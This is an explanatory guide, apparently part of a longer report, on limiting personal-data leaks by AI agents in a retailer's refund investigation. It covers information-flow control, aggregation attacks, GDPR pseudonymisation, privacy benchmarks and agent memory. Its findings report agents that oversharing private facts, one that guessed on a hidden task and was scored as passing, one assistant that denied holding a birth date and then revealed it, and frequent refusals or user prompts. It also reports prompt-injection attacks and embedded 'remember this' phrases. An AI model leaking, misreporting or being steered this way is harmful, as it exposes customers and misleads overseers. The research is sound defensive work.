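| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack messages | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

No attacks succeeded with the checks, compared with 152 without protection. The agent also completed far fewer tasks with the checks, but the drop was smaller with a better model. OpenAI's o1, which reasons before it acts, completed 68% of the travel tasks with FIDES. Some of the failures were by design, because several banking tasks ask the agent to open a file and follow whatever instructions it contains.

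In these tests, FIDES hid data because it was untrusted, not because it was confidential, so hiding customers' details might have larger or smaller drawbacks. One banking task shows that an agent may guess when it cannot see something. The task was to change the password if there was a suspicious transaction. The agent didn't check the transaction descriptions, which were hidden in variables, and changed the password based on the amount alone. The benchmark counted this as a success.

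The labels do not cover what an observer can infer from the agent's actions. If the agent contacts the hardship team only about customers whose notes mention an illness, anyone who sees those calls learns who is ill. Costa and colleagues accept this gap because closing it would block almost every call with visible effects once the agent had read confidential data. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), which builds on their work, also assumes that the user, the main model and the tools are trustworthy. A retailer that wants to keep addresses from its model vendor would have to treat the vendor as a reader too, and hide from the model whatever the vendor may not read.

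Lahjouji and Colaco recommend information-flow control to anyone who can adopt only one advanced mechanism. In their survey, it is the only one that covers both leaks from combining results and leaks across sessions. That is a good reason to use it for an agent that reads customers' messages and writes to outsiders. For the refund corrections, though, tools that accept only record numbers are simpler to build and leave the model with less to leak.

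### Free text that detectors miss

All of these methods depend on recognising personal data, which is hard in free text. A detector that looks for names, email addresses and phone numbers will find nothing in a note that says the customer runs the only pharmacy in the village and has just had an operation. The small model in MaskSQL missed nearly 39% of the sensitive words in single questions, and call-centre notes are longer and messier. Removing one detail may not help if another reveals it. Bagdasarian and colleagues point out that an agent without access to a user's name can often guess it from the email address.

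The retailer should therefore treat notes as personal data even after a detector has cleaned them. If a task depends on the notes, a yes-or-no answer from a separate model exposes much less than a cleaned copy.

### How totals reveal one person

Totals can expose someone without containing any names. The retailer may already block totals that cover fewer than ten refunds, but two permitted totals can still isolate one. Suppose staff issued the 14 unexplained double refunds by hand in September, and the agent asks for these figures:

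| Double refunds issued by hand | Number | Total amount |
|---|---|---|
| All of September | 14 | €3,920 |
| September without the 30th | 13 | €3,310 |

Both groups are large enough to pass. But €3,920 minus €3,310 is €610, the amount of the only such refund on 30 September. Anyone who knows which customer received it now knows the amount. In a payroll, the same subtraction would reveal the newest employee's salary.

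Repeated counts can be just as revealing. The agent might count the double refunds in Galway and get 11, then count those to customers born in 1951 and get 1. If it adds the condition that the notes mention a hospital and still gets 1, it has learned something about that customer's health. A minimum group size would block the last two counts, but the agent could get the same information by counting everyone except that customer and subtracting the result from the total. The database could refuse any total that differs from an earlier one by only a few people, but this check becomes harder as queries accumulate, especially if several users can compare answers.

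### Adding noise to totals

Differential privacy deals with this by adding random noise to each answer, so that no one person's record makes much difference. In the usual definition, D and D′ are two versions of a database that differ by one record, M is the program that produces the answer, and S is any set of possible answers:

```
Pr[M(D) is in S]  ≤  e^ε × Pr[M(D′) is in S]
```

Smaller values of the parameter ε (epsilon) give stronger protection. At ε = 0.5, adding or removing one record can make any answer at most 1.65 times as likely.

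With the most common kind of noise at this setting, a count falls within 6 of the true figure 95% of the time. This hardly matters for the 298 double refunds that fit the retry pattern, but it makes a count of 14 unreliable. Noise distorts sums of money more, because it has to hide the largest amount one record could add. If the retailer caps refunds at €1,000, the average size of the noise is €2,000. That hides the €610 refund, but it also makes the total of €3,920 too inaccurate to use.

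Lahjouji and Colaco point out that the privacy losses from several answers add up predictably, which is a strength of the method but a problem for an agent that sends many queries. Ten answers at ε = 0.5 add up to 5, and one record could then make a set of answers up to 148 times as likely. Keeping the total at 0.5 leaves only 0.05 for each answer, and counts are then reliable only to within about 60. Lahjouji and Colaco also describe the reverse approach, where the user states how accurate an answer must be and the system gives up as little privacy as it can to meet that requirement.

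Differential privacy adds noise to results, which makes it a poor fit for the refund investigation. The agent found the 14 exceptions by subtracting 298 from 312, and noise would have hidden them. The agent also needs exact IDs to correct the refunds. Differential privacy is better for statistics that many people will query about large groups, such as monthly refund rates by country.

### Whether data with stand-ins is still personal data

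Under the GDPR, replacing identifying values with stand-ins is pseudonymisation if reversing it requires information that is kept separately. The result is still personal data for the retailer, because it holds the lookup table. It is less clear whether the data is also personal for a model provider that receives only refund IDs and `[NAME_1]`.

The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, considered a similar question in EDPS v SRB in September 2025. Its press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), sets out the facts. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), which deals with failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular. It pseudonymised some of the comments and sent them to the consultancy Deloitte without first telling the people who wrote them. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU bodies, found that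 this broke the rules.

The court held that pseudonymised data is not necessarily personal data in every case and for everyone. If pseudonymisation prevents a recipient from identifying the people concerned, the data is not personal for that recipient. But the duty to inform people depends on the position of the organisation that collected the data, at the time of collection. The SRB should therefore have told the people whose data it collected about Deloitte, whether or not Deloitte could identify them. The case concerned the separate regulation for EU bodies, which defines personal data in the same way as the GDPR.

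Whether a model provider can identify the retailer's customers therefore depends on what else it has. A provider that receives only refund IDs and payment times probably cannot identify anyone. It may be able to if it also stores the lookup table, if another of the retailer's agents sends it the same IDs with names, or if the notes contain enough detail. Either way, the retailer has to tell its customers that the provider receives their data.

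EU lawmakers may soon write part of this into the GDPR. White reports that the member states' negotiating position includes an amendment on pseudonymisation. An explanatory paper from the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, describes a new Article 29a. The article would set out how to judge whether a person is identifiable and require the European Data Protection Board to specify when pseudonymisation prevents others from identifying people. A revised text from the Council of the EU (2026) added a paragraph on passing pseudonymised data to others. Tar (2026) reports in *EU governments revise GDPR pseudonymized data rules in new digital package compromise* that under a September draft, pseudonymised data is not personal data for an organisation that cannot identify the individual.

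None of this was law when the member states agreed their position in October 2026. The board's draft guidelines on anonymisation, which were open for comment until 30 October, take a similar approach. Chatzitheodorou explains in *It's all 'relative'* that the guidelines accept that the same data may be anonymous for one organisation and personal for another.

Until the rules are final, the retailer would be wise to treat everything it sends the provider as personal data and keep its data processing contract in place. If it relies on the exception instead, it has to be sure that no prompt from any of its agents lets the provider identify a customer, and a single careless note could make that possible.

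## What the agent may repeat, and to whom

Stand-ins and yes-or-no answers keep many records away from the model, but an agent usually still reads some personal data. To explain the last 14 double refunds, the retailer's agent may have had to open call-centre notes, one of which mentions a customer in hospital. The agent needed that note, but the finance manager and the developer who will repair the retry job do not. The retailer therefore needs a rule for every route by which text leaves the agent.

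### One decision for each flow

An agent can repeat what it has read in its answer, in emails and tickets, in the arguments of tool calls and in messages to other agents. Before it does, it should establish who will receive the text, what they need it for and whom the data concerns. Everyone who can open the text counts as a recipient. A calendar invitation reaches everybody who shares the calendar, and a ticket may stay visible to hundreds of employees.

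The agent then picks the least specific form that lets the recipient do their job. A total usually reveals the least, followed by a record number, a masked value and the full value. For the refunds, that could give:

| Outgoing flow | What the recipient has to do | Least specific form that works |
|---|---|---|
| Answer to the finance manager | Understand the cause | Totals |
| Ticket to the developers | Reproduce the fault | Totals and a few refund IDs |
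| Message to an agent checking the 14 cases | Look up 14 refunds | 14 refund IDs |
| Query to a payment provider | Find one payment | That payment's reference |
| Reply to a customer who asks which card received the refund | Recognise the card | Last four digits |
| Letter to an overpaid customer | Know what to return and why | The customer's own name, address and amount |

Giving colleagues a record number instead of the record's contents is often best, because only those with permission to open the customer's file can then see what it says.

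Masking is less reliable. In the simulated shop, agents that saw partly masked addresses still read out the street names. A reader who sees "[medical detail removed]" also learns that there was a medical detail. The system in *PrivacyFlow* (Staab, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2026) therefore leaves out a detail if a masked or vaguer version would reveal something sensitive.

For recurring tasks, the company can settle these questions in advance. *ToolPrivacyBench* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this for a large set of business tasks, giving each a table with a row for every private fact and a column for every tool. In its clinic example, the registration and prescription tools may receive the patient's symptom. The payment tool may receive the insurance type and the last digits of the card, and the message that hands the case to the next team may contain only a pickup number and a status.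 Two people independently relabelled a sample of about 22,000 pairs of fact and tool and agreed on 93%, which suggests that people who share a guideline can draw up these tables fairly consistently.

### Two versions of the refund report

Suppose the agent has finished its investigation and writes this to the finance manager:

> 312 refunds went out twice. The retry job at provider A caused 298 of them. Liam Doyle in customer service entered most of the other 14 by hand. The largest was €610 to Mary Keane of Galway (born 1951), whose notes say she is in hospital and wants the money sent to her daughter Aoife. Tom Reilly, who lost his job in August, received €95 twice.

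Everything in it is true, and an inattentive reader might find it impressively thorough. It also tells the manager about one customer's health, another's unemployment and a daughter who may never have dealt with the company. Deleting the names would not help much, because few women in Galway received €610 twice while in hospital. A better version is:

> 312 refunds went out twice. In 298 cases, provider A's payment service timed out and the retry job sent the refund again 30 minutes later. The job will keep doing this until the developers change it. Employees entered the other 14 twice by hand, and the reason is still unknown. These 14 are worth €3,920 in total, and staff with access to customer accounts can find them under the label "manual-double".

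The second version names nobody, but the manager learns more from it about what to do next. If the manager then wants to phone the 14 customers, that is a new purpose, and the least specific information that serves it is their names and phone numbers.

### How much agents pass on

Agents given no guidance often write something closer to the first version. *AgentDAM* (Zharmagambetov, Pavlova and colleagues, 2025) gave web agents 246 tasks, such as writing a forum post or contacting a shop. Each task came with a chat or email thread that contained both the necessary information and irrelevant private details. In one task, the agent approved a colleague's code as asked, but its comment also mentioned another colleague's upcoming absence, which had come up in the chat.

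The researchers also asked five of the models directly whether sharing the private details would be acceptable:

| Model | Withheld when asked directly | Withheld during the task | Withheld during the task, with a privacy prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 89.0% | 54.1% | 82.1% |
| GPT-4o | 91.5% | 63.8% | 91.5% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 76.8% | 74.8% | 89.4% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 74.8% | 88.2% | 92.3% |
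| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.7% | 88.2% | 93.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | not asked | 90.2% | 93.5% |

Zharmagambetov and colleagues conclude that asking a model about privacy makes it look more careful than it is. But their comparison mistakenly uses the task completion rates, and with the right figures the conclusion clearly holds only for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. The two Llama models were more careful in practice than in their answers. A model's answers about privacy are therefore a poor guide to its behavior, since they can make it look either more or less careful than it is. These are 2024 models that completed fewer than half of the tasks, and some may have withheld details only because they never got as far as writing anything.

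Leaks were much more common when the agent had a free-text box, which gave it room to repeat what it knew. At least one model leaked in 89 of the 96 tasks that involved writing a forum post, but in only one of the 26 that involved adding a product to a wish list.

Business tools have many text fields where an agent can disclose private facts. Hu and colleagues tested nine agents, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on 1,150 invented workflows and 1,000 adapted from other benchmarks. On the invented workflows, the agents sent private facts to tools that did not need them in 16.5% to 28.6% of the cases where they had the opportunity, while scoring between 92 and 98 out of 100 for completing the work. The rate was 51% for tickets and 35% for handoffs between teams. More than 80% of the messages, descriptions and work notes that the agents filled in contained at least one fact that the recipient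 should not have received.

In one run, GPT-5.5 took a patient through registration and payment with few problems. It then wrote a case summary for the next team that included the patient's name, phone number, symptom, insurance type and card digits. Each fact had been necessary at some earlier step. Hu and colleagues suggest as an explanation that the agent reuses everything it has accumulated instead of working out what each recipient needs.

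The standard is strict. The agents never saw the tables listing what each tool could receive, and in doubtful cases the labels allowed tickets and handoffs only a status, a priority, routing information and a next step. A company that wants fuller tickets would count fewer violations, but probably in the same places, so the description field of a ticket is a good place to look first.

Messages between agents appear to have the same weakness, since El Yagoubi and colleagues measured a high leak rate in them. A typical scenario in their benchmark held 29 sensitive fields, but the task required only three. Half of the scenarios included an attack, so the rate reflects attacks as well as ordinary work.

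Newer and more capable models are not reliably more discreet. *Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) introduces AgentCIBench, which tests assistants that can see a user's messages, calendar, to-do list and other applications. Each of its 117 scenarios specifies what the outgoing text must include and what it must leave out. Twelve of the 15 agents leaked in more than half of the scenarios. Gemini 3.1 Pro included everything necessary in 96.6% of them and leaked in 98.3%. Claude Opus 4.7 included everything necessary in 81.2% and leaked in 13.7%. GPT-5.4 leaked in only 18.8%, but it refused 41.9% of the tasks and leaked in about a third of the rest.

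Even Opus was less careful when it had to operate the applications itself. In one run, a user asked it to check the to-do list and send a colleague called Nora a status update. It sent her all 12 items, including those about the vet, the plumber and the dry-cleaner. Opus leaked in six of the 14 runs in which it produced a text. An automated search had selected the scenarios because they tended to make other agents leak, so the rates are useful for comparing agents but are a poor guide to how often ordinary messages leak.

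Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models on AgentCIScope, a set of 936 tasks whose wording encourages oversharing without requesting it, for example by asking for a self-contained briefing. Leakage ranged from 32.5% for Claude Opus 5 to 94.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. On average, agents disclosed credit card details in 17.1% of cases and US social security numbers in 29.4%, but personal preferences in 84.7% and booking details in 76.5%. They seem to protect data that looks secret but treat ordinary sentences about someone's life as background. Most of the sensitive information in call-centre notes is in such sentences.

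### Conclusions assembled from harmless pieces

Suppose a customer has returned maternity clothes, cancelled an order for a cot and asked the retailer to stop sending baby offers. It would be hard to infer much from any one of these facts. An agent that puts them together may conclude that she has lost a pregnancy, and may mention it to be helpful.

*Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measures how often agents disclose such conclusions. In its introductory example, an assistant prepares an expense report from a bank statement, a calendar, a contact list and a search history. It notices a lunch with a recruiter from a competitor and a search about non-compete clauses, and the report it sends to the user's manager reveals that the user may be looking for a job.

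One study tested six models on 1,000 tasks. In each task, two to five tool results each supplied something the task required and one piece of a sensitive conclusion. No single result was enough to support the conclusion, and no task required it. On average, the models completed 98.0% of the tasks and stated or clearly implied the conclusion in 88.6%. This disclosure rate rose from 78.7% with two pieces to 93.4% with five.

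The study establishes that these models rarely withheld a conclusion they could draw. It does not show how often the problem arises in real work, because every task contained all the pieces needed to reach such a conclusion. The measure also ignores who reads the answer, although a user is harmed less by learning something about themselves than by their manager learning it.

Permissions on single columns cannot prevent this, because the agent may need every column involved. The retailer can only treat a conclusion as new personal data and ask whether the recipient needs it. Qiao and colleagues tried three prompts to that effect, one of which limited the answer to what the task required. The prompts lowered the average rate from 89.4% to between 86.7% and 88.0% with the models' reasoning switched off, and from 81.4% to between 69.8% and 73.3% with it on. Training one model for the problem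 reduced its rate from 78.4% to 64.8% on a separate set of tasks, and it completed almost as many tasks as before. All of these rates are far too high for an agent that writes to outsiders.

### Instructions that name the recipient

Prompts worked much better against plain oversharing, at least in some studies. Goel and Gurevych told three agents to name the recipient and list what would be appropriate for them before writing anything. Among the tasks the agents attempted, leakage fell from 51.7% to 16.2%. The share of texts that included everything necessary also rose, from 63.2% to 86.3%.

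Staab and colleagues found almost no benefit from a general instruction to preserve the user's privacy. It changed the share of steps without a violation by at most 3.2 percentage points, and for Gemini 3.8 Flash the share fell from 89.5% to 86.3%. The two studies used different tasks, so wording may not explain the whole difference between their results. It is still a plausible explanation, because an agent told to "preserve privacy" has to work out what that means for each message, while an agent told who the recipient is has somewhere to start. Either instruction is easy to add, and the retailer should use the one that names the recipient.

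It should also limit free text. A message from one agent to another can consist of a refund ID, a question from a fixed list and a status code. A ticket can have fields for the fault, the number of cases and the record numbers. Some description field will usually remain, and checking outgoing text is most useful there. Simple pattern matching is not enough. In a test by El Yagoubi and colleagues, searching for planted markers and known formats such as card numbers found only 18% of leaks, because agents had paraphrased most of the data.

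### Rewriting a tool call before it leaves

An agent that asks a weather service for the forecast at "Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center, 1275 York Avenue" reveals that its user may have cancer. The service needs only the city. Blocking the call would leave the user without a forecast, so *ToolMinimize* changes the argument to "New York, NY" and lets the call proceed.

The program looks for personal details in the arguments and uses the tool's description to judge which ones the tool requires. It can then delete a detail, make it less precise, replace it with an invented value or shorten it. To measure the effect, it gives each detail a cost and adds the costs up:

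```
cost of one detail = sensitivity × exposure × unnecessary
```

Sensitivity runs from 1 to 4. Exposure runs from 0.2 for a tool on the user's own device to 1.0 for an outside company without a data processing contract. The last factor is 1 if the tool does not need the detail and 0 if it does. In the weather example, the hospital's name scores 4 and the street and postcode score 3 each, for a total of 10. After the change, the total is 0.

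In a preliminary study of 20 everyday tasks, between 81% and 88% of the calls by three 2024 models contained unnecessary information. A privacy instruction reduced this to 36% for GPT-4o, but only to 76% for Llama 3.3. In a larger test of 307 calls, rewriting lowered the total cost by 81% to 92%, depending on the model, and typically took less than two milliseconds.

These reductions cover only the details that the program detected. In its basic form, it found 43.5% of direct identifiers such as email addresses and phone numbers, and whatever it missed went out unchanged. The reported task validity of 100% means only that the rewritten arguments still had the required form. When the tools ran, 16 of 20 tasks worked. The other four failed because they needed directions and the program had removed the addresses.

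The basic version also removes nothing from the body of an email, because the email tool requires a body and the basic version treats everything in it as necessary. An optional addition uses a language model to check whether each detail serves the task, which takes nearly a second per call. For the retailer, rewriting suits narrow tools such as the address-matching service, because someone can describe exactly what data they need. Templates are safer for letters and tickets.

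### Checking the plan before anything happens

Some leaks depend on what the recipient already knows. In a trial run by Staab and colleagues, an agent sent a meeting agenda that mentioned procedural deviations and remedial action. The agenda did not mention the confidential audit, so a filter searching it for secrets would find none. But one recipient was the manager under review, who could infer the audit from the items listed.

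Their system, PrivacyFlow, looks for such problems while the agent is still planning:

1. It rates how sensitive the requested data is and notes whether the task would move it from one setting to another, such as from family emails to a public post.
2. It writes a plan that lists each piece of data, where it came from, whom it concerns, who would receive it and what that person already knows.
3. It works out what each recipient could infer from the new data together with that knowledge.
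4. It compares every flow with the purpose for which the data was originally shared.
5. It approves the plan, blocks it, sends it back for changes or asks the user. The preferred changes are to leave data out, then to make it less precise, then to mask it.

Staab and colleagues tested this on 986 sequences of four to eight tasks involving email, calendars and notes. A sequence passed only if no step leaked anything. The usefulness score runs from 0 to 1:

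| Model | Sequences without a leak, before | With PrivacyFlow | Usefulness, before | With PrivacyFlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 51.6% | 81.7% | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 52.9% | 75.1% | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.8% | 68.8% | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38.3% | 75.3% | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Kimi K2 | 13.0% | 58.8% | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 14.6% | 69.8% | 0.90 | 0.72 |

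This is a large improvement, but even in the best result, nearly one sequence in five has a leak. Half of the remaining failures that the researchers classified came from plans that included more than the task required, such as a full street address when the recipient only had to confirm a postcode. With the checks, Gemini 3.8 Flash took 3.9 times as long per sequence and used 2.9 times as many tokens. The approved plan guides the agent but isn't enforced, so the agent can still send something that the plan left out.

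The retailer would gain little from such checks on its standard letters, because the mail tool already controls their contents. They make more sense for messages that nobody could have drafted in advance, such as an agent's answer to a supplier's question or its summary of a dispute for a lawyer. The mail tool should keep its hard limits either way.

### When the agent withholds too much

An agent that never repeats personal information can't properly help the people whose data it protects. A patient with an allergy wants the surgeon to know about it, and a customer who was overpaid needs a letter that states the right amount.

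Much of the usefulness that agents lose to privacy protection is lost when there was no leak to prevent. On Gemini 3.8 Flash, PrivacyFlow stopped 382 leaks and introduced 57, but it also caused 240 new task failures. In 201 of these, the agent leaked nothing with or without the checks. Most were incomplete actions, such as an email missing a detail the recipient needed.

A filter that isn't given the task does far worse. Goel and Gurevych had a separate model remove unsuitable content from each finished text without telling it what the text was for. Leakage fell from 37.7% to 10.2%, but the share of texts that included everything necessary fell from 63.3% to 22.5%. The instruction to name the recipient reduced leakage almost as much and improved the texts.

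The rules for a flow should therefore list what the text must include as well as what it must leave out. For the letter, the required items might be the amount, the date, the reason and how to return the money. A program can check for all four before the letter goes out.

When the agent leaves out something the reader might expect, it should say so. In the better refund report, the agent tells the manager that 14 cases remain unexplained and who can open them. If it had left them out without saying so, the manager would have believed that the retry job explained everything. The agent can describe what it omitted by category ("customer details are in the account system") to avoid revealing what the notes contain.

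Asking the user is a reasonable last resort, but models differ widely in how often they do it. With PrivacyFlow, Gemini 3.8 Flash asked in 3.1% of steps and GPT-5.4 in 89.4%. GPT-5.4's results look nearly perfect if approved requests count as safe, but the user in these tests was another model that accepted most proposals. A person would soon tire of so many requests. The retailer's agent should ask only when the written rules leave real doubt about the recipient or the purpose.

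### When the agent finds something alarming

Suppose the agent reads the notes on the 14 refunds and happens to find that five of the refunds went to the same bank account. It also happens to find that one customer told the call centre last week that she saw no point in going on living.

The bank account is relevant to the task because the manager asked why refunds went out twice, and possible fraud is part of the answer. The agent can report that five of the 14 refunds went to one account and recommend that internal audit look into it. It should not name the account holder or accuse anyone, because there may be an innocent explanation, such as a family sharing an account.

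The customer's remark has nothing to do with double payments, and there is a serious case for not reporting it. She was talking to someone about a refund and did not expect a program to assess her state of mind. If agents report whatever they come across, every routine query becomes a search of people's private lives, and customers and employees may become afraid to say anything that is recorded. The agent also knows very little about her situation. The employee who took the call may have contacted the emergency services within minutes and recorded that elsewhere.

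But few people would accept that excuse from a human clerk who had read the same note. The rules limiting what personal data may be used for exist to protect the customer, and staying silent could lead to her death. The GDPR allows an organisation to process personal data when necessary to protect someone's vital interests.

The simplest alternative is for the agent to tell the user. A person then decides what to do, and the agent contacts nobody on its own initiative. But the finance manager still has no need to know about a customer's mental health, and no training in how to respond. If the agent had found signs of fraud instead, the user might be the person responsible.

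The agent could also contact the police or a doctor directly, but this risks harm from false alarms. To take invented but plausible numbers, suppose an agent reads 10,000 notes a year, ten of which describe a real danger. It recognises nine of the ten, but also wrongly raises the alarm over 1% of the rest, or about 100 notes. Sending the police to 100 homes by mistake would do considerable harm, whereas a trained employee could review all 109 flagged notes in a day or two.

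Anthropic and OpenAI also discourage their models from reporting misconduct to outsiders. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude includes privacy among the values Claude should weigh. It asks Claude, for now, to all but rule out reporting misconduct to outsiders without authorisation. Claude may raise its concern with the people it works for or decline to continue. Anthropic's reasons are that the model's judgement is not yet good enough and that mistakes could be serious. The September 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave, similarly says that a model should not make itself an enforcer of law or morality, and mentions whistleblowing as an example. Its privacy section deals mainly with users who request private information about other people.

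Neither document can specify which employee at the retailer the agent should notify about the customer. The retailer has to decide that before the agent starts work. It could list a few kinds of discovery that justify a notice, such as a danger to someone's life or signs of serious fraud, and name a trained contact for each. The notice should contain a record number and a category, for example "customer note 5127, possible risk to life". The contact can open the note under their own access rights. The agent should not quote the note, mention it in the refund report or search the customer's other records for confirmation.

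If the retailer has named no contact, the agent can tell the manager that a customer record needs urgent attention from someone authorised to read it, and give the record's number. This reveals much less than the note does, and it gives a person the chance to act.

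## What stays in context, memory and files after the task

Once the finance manager has the refund report and the trained contact has the notice about customer note 5127, the agent has finished. But the text of that note may still be in the agent's context, in a summary of the session, in its memory and on the vendor's servers. The GDPR's storage limitation principle applies to every copy, so the retailer has to know where copies arise, how long they last and how to remove them:

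| Place | How the copy arises | How long it lasts if nobody acts | How to clear it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool results in the context | The program resends them at each step | Until the session ends, or longer if the program saves sessions | Drop each result after use, and start a new session for each task |
| Summary of a long session | The model condenses the context when it nears its size limit | As long as the session | Remove the rows first, then summarise |
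| Agent memory | The agent saves a note for later sessions | Usually until someone deletes it | Give each note an expiry date and a list of its sources |
| Cached query results | A program stores a result to avoid running the query again | Until the expiry time, if the developer set one | Set a short expiry, and clear the cache when permissions change |
| Exported files | The agent writes a spreadsheet or script | Until someone deletes it, and longer in backups | Use a temporary folder that the program empties after each run |
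| Model provider | Prompts and replies pass through its servers | Often up to 30 days, with exceptions | Agree on shorter terms, and delete stored sessions and files |

Technical logs hold copies as well, and they need rules of their own.

An agent can leak old results before the session ends. If the manager asks a second question, the agent's reply may reveal information that its first reply left out, as often happened in *PrivacyPeek*.

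A summary can keep a detail after the original row is gone. Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Forget the Lineage*, planted 71 secrets, such as door codes, in long conversations and had a small model write summaries and lists of facts from each session. The model copied 60 of the secrets word for word. The retailer's agent should therefore first write down its findings as totals and record numbers. The program can then delete the raw rows before asking for a summary.

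### Copies at the model provider

Anthropic deletes what customers send and receive through its programming interface (API) within 30 days, according to its *How long do you store my organization's data?*. It keeps data longer if the customer uses a service such as file storage, or if the law or the enforcement of its usage policy requires it. But session transcripts from agents that run on its Managed Agents service stay until the customer deletes them, unless the customer hosts the sessions itself, according to Anthropic's *API and data retention*.

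By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-detection logs, which may contain prompts and responses, for up to 30 days. Some features also store data they need to function, which OpenAI calls "application state". The retailer has to check how long each of these features keeps data.

Both companies offer some customers an arrangement called zero data retention, though the terms still allow some retention. Anthropic does not store these customers' data after returning the response, except to comply with the law or combat misuse, but it does keep the results of its safety classifiers. Since 9 June 2026, it has also required data retention for its most capable class of models, even for customers with this arrangement. *Zero Data Retention for Claude and Anthropic*, a guide by the consultancy IntuitionLabs, gives the retention period as 30 days and lists Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 as the models covered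 at the time. A retailer may therefore lose zero data retention just by switching to a stronger model.

By contrast, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), published in August, announces that eligible API customers will keep zero data retention and previews a safety system meant to detect risks across several requests. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) notes that the arrangement does not cover people on the Free, Plus, Go and Pro plans. If an employee pastes refund rows into a personal ChatGPT account, any terms the retailer has negotiated do not apply.

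### What the agent may remember

Memory is the place where the retailer has most control, because it can decide what goes in. A workable rule is that the agent may remember how to do a task, but not facts about people, unless the person or the purpose calls for it. One way to apply it is to ask whether a note would still be useful if the company had entirely different customers. The agent could save this after the refund investigation:

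```
Task:     find out why refunds went out twice
Table:    refunds (times_paid, provider, first_paid_at, second_paid_at)
Start:    count by provider, compare with each provider's total
Cause:    provider A's retry job, second payment after 30 minutes
Caution:  times_paid may count attempts; check provider records
Open:     cases labelled "manual-double" in the account system
```

The note leaves out Mary Keane, her hospital stay and the employee who entered most of the 14 refunds by hand. It also leaves out the refund IDs, because authorised staff can find them using the label.

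A query saved because it worked may contain `WHERE last_name = 'Keane'`, which puts a customer's name into what looks like a technical note. The program should replace such values with a placeholder before it saves the query.

An agent sometimes needs to remember something about a particular person. A customer may ask the company to send all letters in large print, or a support agent may need to know next week what it promised today. Even then, the customer's own record is usually a better place for this information than the agent's memory, since the company already controls who can read the record and knows how to correct and delete it. The agent can keep a case number in memory to find the record again.

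The agent also should not save something just because a text it has read contains the word "remember". *FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) measured how much five consumer assistants stored about invented people with 83 personal details each. After ordinary conversations with no request to remember anything, Copilot had stored 39.8% of the details and Claude 31.3%. When the details came in pasted text with phrases such as "remember this", Copilot stored 65.1% and Claude 47.0%. The conversations differed in other ways too, so the phrases may not explain the whole increase. But call-centre notes often contain such phrases ("remember to ring the daughter first"), so the retailer should let only the user's own instructions or a fixed form trigger a save.

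### Stored facts in the wrong setting

The main argument for a sparse memory comes from *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave models about 147 stored facts on each of ten invented people, then asked for messages to recipients such as a landlord, a doctor or a loan officer. On average, a message needed 7 of these facts, and 84 did not belong in it. The researchers did not count the rest, which were debatable.

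They ran each task five times and recorded a fact as leaked if it turned up even once where it did not belong:

| Model | Facts leaked at least once | Necessary facts included |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.8% | 44.0% |
| GPT-5 | 25.1% | 56.6% |
| o3 | 38.5% | 55.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.4% | 59.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.4% | 52.8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 69.1% | 57.6% |

In the published examples, a landlord learned of a suspended nursing licence, and an HR benefits coordinator received the case number of a divorce.

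These rates are cumulative, so they are higher than the rate for a single message, but cumulative risk is what a person with a long-lived assistant faces. For GPT-5, the share was 0.1% after one task, 9.6% after 40, and 25.1% when it did each task five times. Someone who checked only a few messages would probably have found nothing wrong.

The researchers then kept the necessary facts constant and gradually added unsuitable ones. As they added more, GPT-5 leaked more, but its messages did not become more complete. Stricter privacy prompts reduced the leaks but also led the model to leave out facts the recipient needed. At least for these tasks, the extra facts added risk and no benefit.

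The experiment has limits. Its models are from 2025, and each received every stored fact in its prompt, whereas many memory systems retrieve only a few. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) did not use the experiment's data for its main tests, partly because many of the facts make sense only together and many labels are missing. Some of the missing labels are probably for the debatable cases.

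Commercial assistants show the same weakness. Jarin and colleagues found that the memory page users can open listed far fewer details than the assistants disclosed when asked specific questions, a gap of 21 percentage points on average. When asked directly for one user's birth date, Copilot replied that it didn't have it, then gave the date in response to a trickier prompt. Gemini, which could send email, passed 59 of the 83 details to an outside recipient at least once, under prompts designed to make it do so. The audit covered free accounts and only two invented people, so the percentages are rough, but it shows that the list of saved notes is a poor guide to what an agent has retained.

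### Results that carry their source columns

A stored result can break the rules even if it contains no personal detail. Suppose the finance department's agent uses income data to pick out "high-value customers" and saves the list. The marketing department, which isn't allowed to see incomes, asks its own agent for high-value customers and gets the saved list. Marketing now knows roughly which income bracket everyone on the list is in.

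As a remedy, *Lineage-Aware Memory Governance* (Sangaraju and Vissa, October 2026) proposes a system that saves each result with its lineage, a record of the tables, columns and filters that produced it. When someone asks for the result, the system compares the sensitive columns in that record with the columns the person may read. If any are off limits, it skips the stored result and runs a new query under the person's own access rights.

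In simulations with two sets of tables, ordinary shared memory gave people results they weren't authorized to see in 18.8% and 25.5% of cases. The new system prevents all such leaks by design if its lineage records are complete. The records have to be nearly complete, though. When they listed only half of the columns, 16.3% of cases in the first simulation still leaked, compared with 18.8% without protection. Leaks disappeared at 75% completeness in one simulation and 90% in the other.

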